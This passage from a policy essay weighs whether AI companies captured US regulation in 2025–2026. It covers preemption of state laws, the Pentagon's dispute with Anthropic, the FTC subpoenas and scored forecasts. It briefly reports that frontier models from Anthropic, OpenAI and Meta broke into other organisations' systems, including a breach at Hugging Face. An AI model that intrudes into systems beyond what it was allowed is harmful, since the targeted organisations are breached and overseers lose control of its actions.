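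The Senate rejected the moratorium, the industry's main request, by a margin of 98 votes, which a captured legislature would be unlikely to do. However, Leading the Future did not yet exist, so the vote cannot show how Congress behaves when the network's money is at stake. The industry was also divided. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium, so senators who voted against it were siding with one large AI company against others.

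In December 2025 Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but gave up for lack of support. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a draft federal law that would preempt state AI laws but leave in place state rules on matters such as child safety. The White House published its recommendations for that law in March 2026.

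An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so California's SB 53 remained in force and New York's RAISE Act kept its starting date. Trump's order is still better evidence of capture than his repeal of Biden's order, because he took the industry's side on a question that split his party. Republicans have traditionally defended the states against Washington, and many Republican governors and attorneys general had opposed the moratorium. But Trump may also have believed his stated reason, that 50 different sets of rules would slow the country in a race with China, without companies having persuaded him.

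### Two federal bills and a leaked draft

By the summer of 2026, members of Congress were also trying to write their own rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian agency. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that this oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

On 29 September opponents blocked a separate bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord the same day. Capture would produce this outcome, but so would a simple preference for voluntary rules among Trump and his allies in Congress. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what the six companies told the members who blocked the bill. A company that praised the accord in public but lobbied for the bill in private would not fit the capture explanation well.

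Two weeks later Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would let evaluators work without a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

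The draft fits Yandle's account, in which large firms want uniform national rules that are built around tests they already run and give officials little room to stop a product. It is awkward for Anthropic, which had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for stronger rules. But the draft does not directly contradict the group's position, because the group opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" and Anthropic could argue that its bill supplied them. Anthropic also had a less selfish reason to want a judge involved. Within the previous eight months, federal officials had declared it a supply-chain risk and used export controls to take its best models out of public use. After that, even a company that cared only about safety would want a court to check such decisions.

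The table compares what companies asked for with what they had obtained by early December 2026.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A federal law that overrides state AI rules | OpenAI in 2025; Leading the Future | The Senate removed the moratorium; the December order threatens states but repeals nothing |
| No override without adequate federal safeguards | Anthropic, through Public First Action | Congress has passed neither an override nor the safeguards |
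| A less demanding federal review of new models | Musk and Zuckerberg, by telephone in May 2026 | Trump delayed his order by 12 days; it asks for 30 days of early access, where an earlier draft asked for 90 |
| More money for the federal testing institute | OpenAI | The budget stayed at about $10 million |
| A court hearing before the government can block a model | Anthropic, in its draft bill | Not law |

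No company got its main request into a statute, and Peltzman's version of the theory again fits better than Stigler's. But a company that wants light regulation benefits nearly as much from a deadlocked Congress as from one that supports its position. Frontier developers still have no general federal duty to test a model before they release it. Capture could explain that, but so could inertia, since Congress passes few major laws on any subject.

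### Rules that favour large firms

Companies that write the rules for their own benefit may also want strict ones, if the burden falls mainly on smaller rivals. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models is the best place to look for this second form of capture.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a meeting on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Other reports suggested that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. The framework appears not to cover models with openly published weights,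 which many of the smaller developers make.

This exemption appears to help small companies, because they avoid a review that can last 30 days, during which even the developer's own staff may have only limited use of the model. Some of Nolan's sources thought it would help companies trying to catch up. This is the opposite of Stigler's barriers to entry, which favor established companies.

Smaller developers complain that the review could lose them customers. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that security officials have examined, even if the review was voluntary and proved little. The review would then work as an unofficial seal of approval, and the large firms would get something valuable in return for their 30 days. Developers that cannot submit a model would miss out on that advantage, and companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they did not know whether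 they were allowed to submit one.

The complaint is plausible, but it comes from companies with an interest in making it, and nothing in Nolan's account suggests that the large developers asked for open models to be left out. Officials may have had a practical reason for leaving them out, because a review before release gives little control over a model that anyone can later download and modify. Oddly, the exemption also covers the Chinese open models that most worry officials in Washington. There would be evidence for the suspicion if a government department or large buyer started to require reviewed models, or if a small company asked for a review and was refused while a large one with a similar model got it.

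Critics of the framework disagree about whether it burdens AI companies or favours them. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's, while Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that only the companies know what is in the rulebook. Both could be right, because secret rules can suit the companies involved in the discussions while burdening the rest.

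### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can also hurt a large company that displeases it. The Pentagon had been using Claude under a contract that kept Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the armed forces. Hegseth also said military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

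The Pentagon argued that the law already governs surveillance and weapons, and that a private company should not be able to veto military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without a human, that the law on surveillance had not kept up with what AI can do, and that the government was punishing it for saying so. Both positions are reasonable as far as the contract goes, since either side can refuse a deal whose terms it doesn't accept.

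Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended them in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order permanently blocks the wider campaign, including the instructions to other agencies and contractors, but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

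Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, in a case that Fortune's *Judge* (2026) had described as separate and narrower. The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, and this court reviewed its use of only one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, takes the ruling as confirming Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. After the two decisions, the narrower label stood, the wider measures remained blocked, and Anthropic was considering what to do next.

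The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a department can have a good reason to avoid a supplier and still go much further than that reason requires. If the Pentagon had only wanted dependable software, it could have ended the contract. It also told contractors to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic, which did a great deal to frighten other suppliers without making military software more dependable. These additional measures are the best evidence in the American record for the eighth prediction.

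OpenAI's treatment strengthens the evidence. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. This comes close to the comparison of similar companies that the eighth prediction requires. The match is imperfect because OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits to existing law, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law changed. Officials may sincerely have thought this difference important.

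The supply-chain label is a power created for security, not AI safety. The June export controls on Mythos and Fable are closer to a safety power, and they also hit Anthropic, while OpenAI was only asked to limit its launch. But the controls responded to a real hazard, because outside reviewers had partly confirmed how well Mythos could hack. The White House also objected to Collin Burns as head of the testing institute because he had worked at Anthropic, which again suggests hostility to the company. That hostility had limits, since Trump invited Anthropic to sign his accord within days of the appeals court's decision.

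### The trade commission's investigation

The investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is a cleaner test because it covers more than one company. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

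The FTC presents its inquiry as an ordinary use of its existing powers, and it has a documented reason to investigate. Both companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, and a company that advertises its safeguards and then loses control of a model may have misled its customers. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models, but a fair investigation could have the same effects.

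So far the case counts slightly against the eighth prediction. OpenAI received a subpoena even though it had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, and its president was one of the largest donors to a network that shared the administration's views on state laws. How the FTC concludes the case will be a harder test. OpenAI's models caused the most serious known breach, the one at Hugging Face, so an even-handed regulator would be expected to treat OpenAI at least as severely as Anthropic. Meta also disclosed a breach in August. A large penalty for Anthropic alone, on facts no worse than the others', would be strong evidence that officials were using a consumer protection law to settle a quarrel.

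## Forecasts made before the events, scored

Anyone who derives predictions in 2026 already knows the results, but people who published forecasts before the events did not. Their forecasts also show which events surprised informed observers and which ones they expected.

### The scoring rule

To count, a forecast needs a named source, a date before the outcome, and wording that some plausible outcome would contradict. It is right if it had come true by its deadline, or by 5 December 2026 if it set none, and wrong if it had not. It is partly right if it made two claims and only one came true. It is too vague if its supporters and its critics could both claim success. Forecasts whose deadlines have not passed get no score. Any reason given for a forecast gets a separate score, because a theory deserves little credit for an event that happened for a different reason.

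The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 10 per cent chance do sometimes happen.

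### Forecasts that companies would fall short

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues predicted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that self-regulation would not be enough. The white paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made a similar forecast that September, even though METR was advising on how to write such policies.

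The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the idea, then defended the policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards, attacked them in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In May 2024, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, wrote about OpenAI's structure in *The Economist*, in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*.

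| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Self-regulation is "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" | Models broke into other organisations' systems, but there was no catastrophe | Too vague |
| METR, September 2023 | Voluntary commitments will not adequately contain the risks | The same | Too vague |
| Christiano, 2023 | Voluntary commitments are "unlikely to be universally adopted" | Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had no framework in November 2025 | Right |
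| Christiano, 2023 | Company policies will make effective regulation more likely | The EU, California and New York wrote frameworks into law, with little effect yet on how companies handle dangerous models | Partly right |
| Campos, October 2023 | An exception for companies that fear worse rivals is "effectively killing commitments" | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and cited rivals | Right |
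| Campos, October 2023 | Policymakers will probably adopt a weak version of the policies | California lets companies choose their own tests; the EU requires them to reduce the risks | Partly right |
| Toner and McCauley, May 2024 | Self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" | OpenAI lifted its profit cap and dropped its plan to end nonprofit control only after officials stepped in | Right |

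The white paper's forecast fails the rule because nobody defined "sufficient". Anderljung and Korinek (2024), two of its lead authors, were more specific six months later. Their article for the website Lawfare, *Frontier AI Regulation*, predicted that voluntary measures would become less adequate as models improved, more companies joined in and competition grew, but it gave no level of harm that would confirm or refute the prediction.

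Their remarks on the law were easier to check. They warned that it was unclear how the government could stop a dangerous release if the Commerce Department learned of one. In June 2026, the department used export controls, a power they had not listed, against Anthropic's models. That autumn, the FTC investigated Anthropic and OpenAI under its power over unfair business practices, which was on their list. As they expected, officials had to rely on laws written for other purposes.

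Campos predicted the outcome correctly but was slightly off about the mechanism. He called the exception a "white knight clause" because it lets a company that thinks of itself as good race ahead to stop the bad ones, and he pointed out that every company thinks of itself as good. He acknowledged that Anthropic's first framework had only a weak version of the clause. Anthropic eventually withdrew the promise itself without invoking an exception, although it used much the same argument. Campos also doubted that companies would adopt ambitious policies unless governments required them to, and OpenAI's partial halt on Astra is the best evidence against that view.

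Toner and McCauley had an easier task. They had already lost their board seats in the fight over Altman, and much of their article explains why OpenAI's structure had failed. Because they wrote "reliably", a few successes, such as the safety committee's delays, would not refute their forecast. But it would have failed if OpenAI had kept its profit cap and nonprofit control through the funding rounds of 2024 and 2025 without any official stepping in.

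### The cartel that Andreessen expected

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known forecast of government failure in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed Yandle's distinction between Baptists, here the people who sincerely feared AI, and bootleggers, the chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win", he wrote. His example was the American banking law of 2010, which reformers wanted as a curb on the largest banks. He argued that those banks had turned it to their own advantage. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted the passage on 6 June 2023, which confirms that he had published it by then.

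He had some grounds for concern. A month later, the white paper co-written by employees of three leading developers discussed licensing frontier models. Anderljung and Korinek later conceded that regulation might concentrate the market, and proposed subsidies for smaller developers and stronger antitrust enforcement.

By December 2026, no cartel had appeared and Congress had passed no licensing law. The White House framework appears to leave out the open models that Andreessen wanted to protect. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a "brief flirtation" with licensing before the June order.

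Andreessen was partly right about the outcome. Wealthy businesspeople influenced the rules and safety campaigners were disappointed, as he predicted, but he was wrong about how this would happen. He expected large companies to use the campaigners' cause to get strict rules that shut out competitors, but when Musk and Zuckerberg telephoned the president in May 2026, they wanted looser rules.

The best evidence for Andreessen's mechanism is the export controls on Anthropic. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the government acted "apparently because another company tipped it off" to a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. If a competitor tipped off the government to hurt Anthropic, it used a security power much as Andreessen's bootleggers would. But the loophole may also have been real, and the controls hit a market leader, not a start-up.

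A second difficulty is that Andreessen worked to prevent what he had forecast. He gave $25 million to Leading the Future. *The Precautionary Empire*, published by his firm a16z, repeats his argument and presents the firm's political programme as a response to it. The absence of a cartel may therefore mean that he was wrong about the danger or that people like him averted it. He also set no deadline for the forecast, although in the same essay he criticised people who fear AI for not saying what would falsify their view.

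A more specific forecast of capture was wrong. After Trump called off the signing in May, many observers thought Sacks and Musk had killed the order, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, but Trump signed it 12 days later.

### Other forecasts about Washington and the industry

Several people expected the US testing institute to close if Biden's order was revoked. The law firm Clifford Chance reported this concern in *AI Pulse Check* (2024). It also reported that more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a letter asking Congress to write the institute into law. In early 2025, after Trump revoked the order, LessWrong forum user Robert Cousineau bet that the institute would close. He described the bet in *Robert Cousineau's Shortform*, then changed his mind and predicted a reorganisation. He sold his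 shares at a small profit even though his original forecast was wrong, so profit can be a poor measure of accuracy.

Some forecasts fit neither the market-failure nor the government-failure view. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to Campos that politicians would have many chances to improve AI regulation, even if the first law was weak. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt policies like its own. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR promote such policies, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had also wanted them to make companies work urgently on reducing risks. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

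| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Companies will use safety campaigns to obtain a cartel | Businesspeople influenced the rules, mostly to loosen them | Partly right; wrong mechanism |
| Clifford Chance, November 2024 | The testing institute "may be dismantled" | It outlived the order but lost its director and stopped publishing in 2026 | Too vague |
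| Cousineau, early 2025 | The institute is "likely to be shuttered in the near future" | The Commerce Department renamed it and kept it | Wrong; his revised forecast was right |
| Hubinger, October 2023 | "New policy windows will keep arising in rapid succession" | California, New York, the EU and the White House all acted within three years | Right |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Other developers will adopt similar policies | Eleven did, but several developers, including Anthropic, later weakened or dropped their promises to pause | Partly right |
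| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | None so far, though security officials now get early access to some models | Not due |

Anthropic's hope was not quite a forecast, and it came true only if Anthropic meant written policies and not promises to stop.

Aschenbrenner could still be right. On 18 May, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 13 per cent chance that the federal government would take a stake in OpenAI by the end of 2026, according to Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?*. But owning shares in one company would fall well short of running a project.

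### What the markets expected

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates, ran a question on whether OpenAI's nonprofit board would cease to govern the company's commercial operations before 2026. On 22 December 2024, five days before OpenAI formally announced its restructuring plan (Fortune, 2024), 33 forecasters together put the chance at 90 per cent. The estimate fell to 2.5 per cent during 2025.

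| Question | Source, date and probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI's nonprofit board lose control before 2026? | Metaculus, 22 December 2024: 90% | It kept control | 0.81 |
| The same question | Metaculus, later copy from 2025: 2.5% | It kept control | 0.0006 |
| Will a president revoke or materially amend Order 14110 before November 2028? | Metaculus, undated: 89% | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 0.01 |
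| Will Congress pass an AI regulation bill before 2026? | Metaculus, 18 August 2025: 5% | It passed no general AI law | 0.0025 |
| The same question | Metaculus, 1 November 2025: 1% | It passed no general AI law | 0.0001 |
| Will a new federal law or order impose an AI safety requirement in 2026? | Manifold, May 2026: 26% | None by 5 December | 0.07 if none follows |
| Will federal rules mandate safety checks before 20 January 2029? | Metaculus, 18 August 2025: 35% | Not due | None |
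| The same question | Metaculus, 1 November 2025: 25% | Not due | None |

The forecasters' large error over OpenAI came mainly from misjudging officials. They correctly predicted that OpenAI would try to end nonprofit control, but they did not expect two attorneys general to oppose it. Their tiny errors over Congress show less skill than they seem to, because Congress passes few major laws and almost anyone would have predicted that it wouldn't pass one.

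The 26 per cent question depends on whether a rule is binding, so the June order shouldn't count. The White House insisted that the order was voluntary, and Fortune quotes it as saying, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

*Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?*, from the news site Improve the News, collects statements on that question. On 8 November 2024 the economist Samuel Hammond predicted that Trump would repeal the order on his first day, which he did. The law firm Mintz and the lawyer Oliver Roberts also predicted a repeal, and both gave Trump's campaign promise as the reason. None of those quoted mentioned pressure from AI companies.

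Such confidence makes the revocation even weaker evidence of capture. If the election alone made the revocation 95 per cent likely, the likelihood ratio could be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong asked on the prediction market Manifold whether Anthropic's RSP security commitments, as they stood on 28 October 2023, would make the company pause scaling for at least a month. He and Hubinger were to judge the outcome together. In February 2025 traders put the probability at 21 per cent. Anthropic did delay a training run in November 2026, partly to improve security, but by then it had withdrawn the old promise and was not obliged to wait. The question should therefore probably resolve No, which gives the traders' forecast a Brier score of 0.04.

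### One restructuring, two answers

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 shows how much a forecast's score can depend on the question's wording. Manifold's *OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?* required OpenAI's core business to become a for-profit corporation and leave the nonprofit board's control. It resolved No for 2024. In the 2025 version, the market's creator first wrote that the nonprofit would count as having lost control if it held control only through shares. A day later, when the terms were public, he judged that the nonprofit was still in charge, and the probability was 7 per cent.

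Polymarket's rules counted any public benefit corporation as a for-profit. Struct's *OpenAI becomes a for profit in 2025*, which tracks Polymarket trades, shows Yes shares at 99.9 cents on the dollar. Traders on the two sites agreed about the facts but gave opposite answers to questions that sound the same.

David Friedberg, a host of the *All-In* podcast, predicted that OpenAI would be unable to convert to a for-profit in 2025. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks the hosts' forecasts, restates this as a prediction that OpenAI would not complete a "legally clean" conversion to a "fully conventional" for-profit. These added qualifiers make it much easier to score him as right. Judged by his original prediction, he was partly right, because OpenAI removed its profit cap but remained under nonprofit control.

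*Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit control*, a post written after OpenAI reversed its plan in May 2025, treated nonprofit control and the profit caps as separate issues. It said the caps would likely end, and they did. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* later described the result as a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the caps. *Four predictions* also doubted that the nonprofit would meaningfully constrain the company, but that prediction is too vague to score without an agreed measure of constraint.

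### Forecasts that nobody remembers

People tend to repeat the forecasts that came true. Suppose 40 commentators each make a forecast by tossing a coin, and 20 are right. If others later recall 90 per cent of the correct forecasts and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, they will remember 18 correct forecasts and six wrong ones, and the commentators will appear to have been right 75 per cent of the time.

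Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, gets no score for Anthropic's retreat in February 2026. He wrote afterwards that people should recognise he had been "right to call it empty". A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the subject asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. He may well have done so, but without the original statement nobody can tell whether he predicted this retreat or only expressed a general distrust.

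Collections of forecasts have similar problems. Improve the News quotes 17 statements about Biden's order, and only one expresses doubt that Trump could fully repeal it. Three of the statements, including the doubtful one, are dated after the revocation. Those may be the dates when someone added them to the site, but the statements still fail the scoring rule. The betting site Kalshi opened its own market on the question on 9 November 2024, four days after the election had made the answer fairly obvious. Markets also cover only events someone thought to ask about, so they can miss the biggest surprises.

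A forecaster can reduce this bias by publishing a fixed list of predictions and grading all of them. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, does this. Its tenth prediction for the year to autumn 2026 was that Trump would issue an unconstitutional order banning state AI laws. He signed an order against such laws in December 2025, but it threatens states with lawsuits and funding cuts and does not itself ban the laws, so the prediction is partly right. After he signed it, traders in *SOAI#10*, a Manifold market on how the report would grade this prediction, put the chance of a Yes at 82 per cent. The method's weakness is that the report grades its own predictions.
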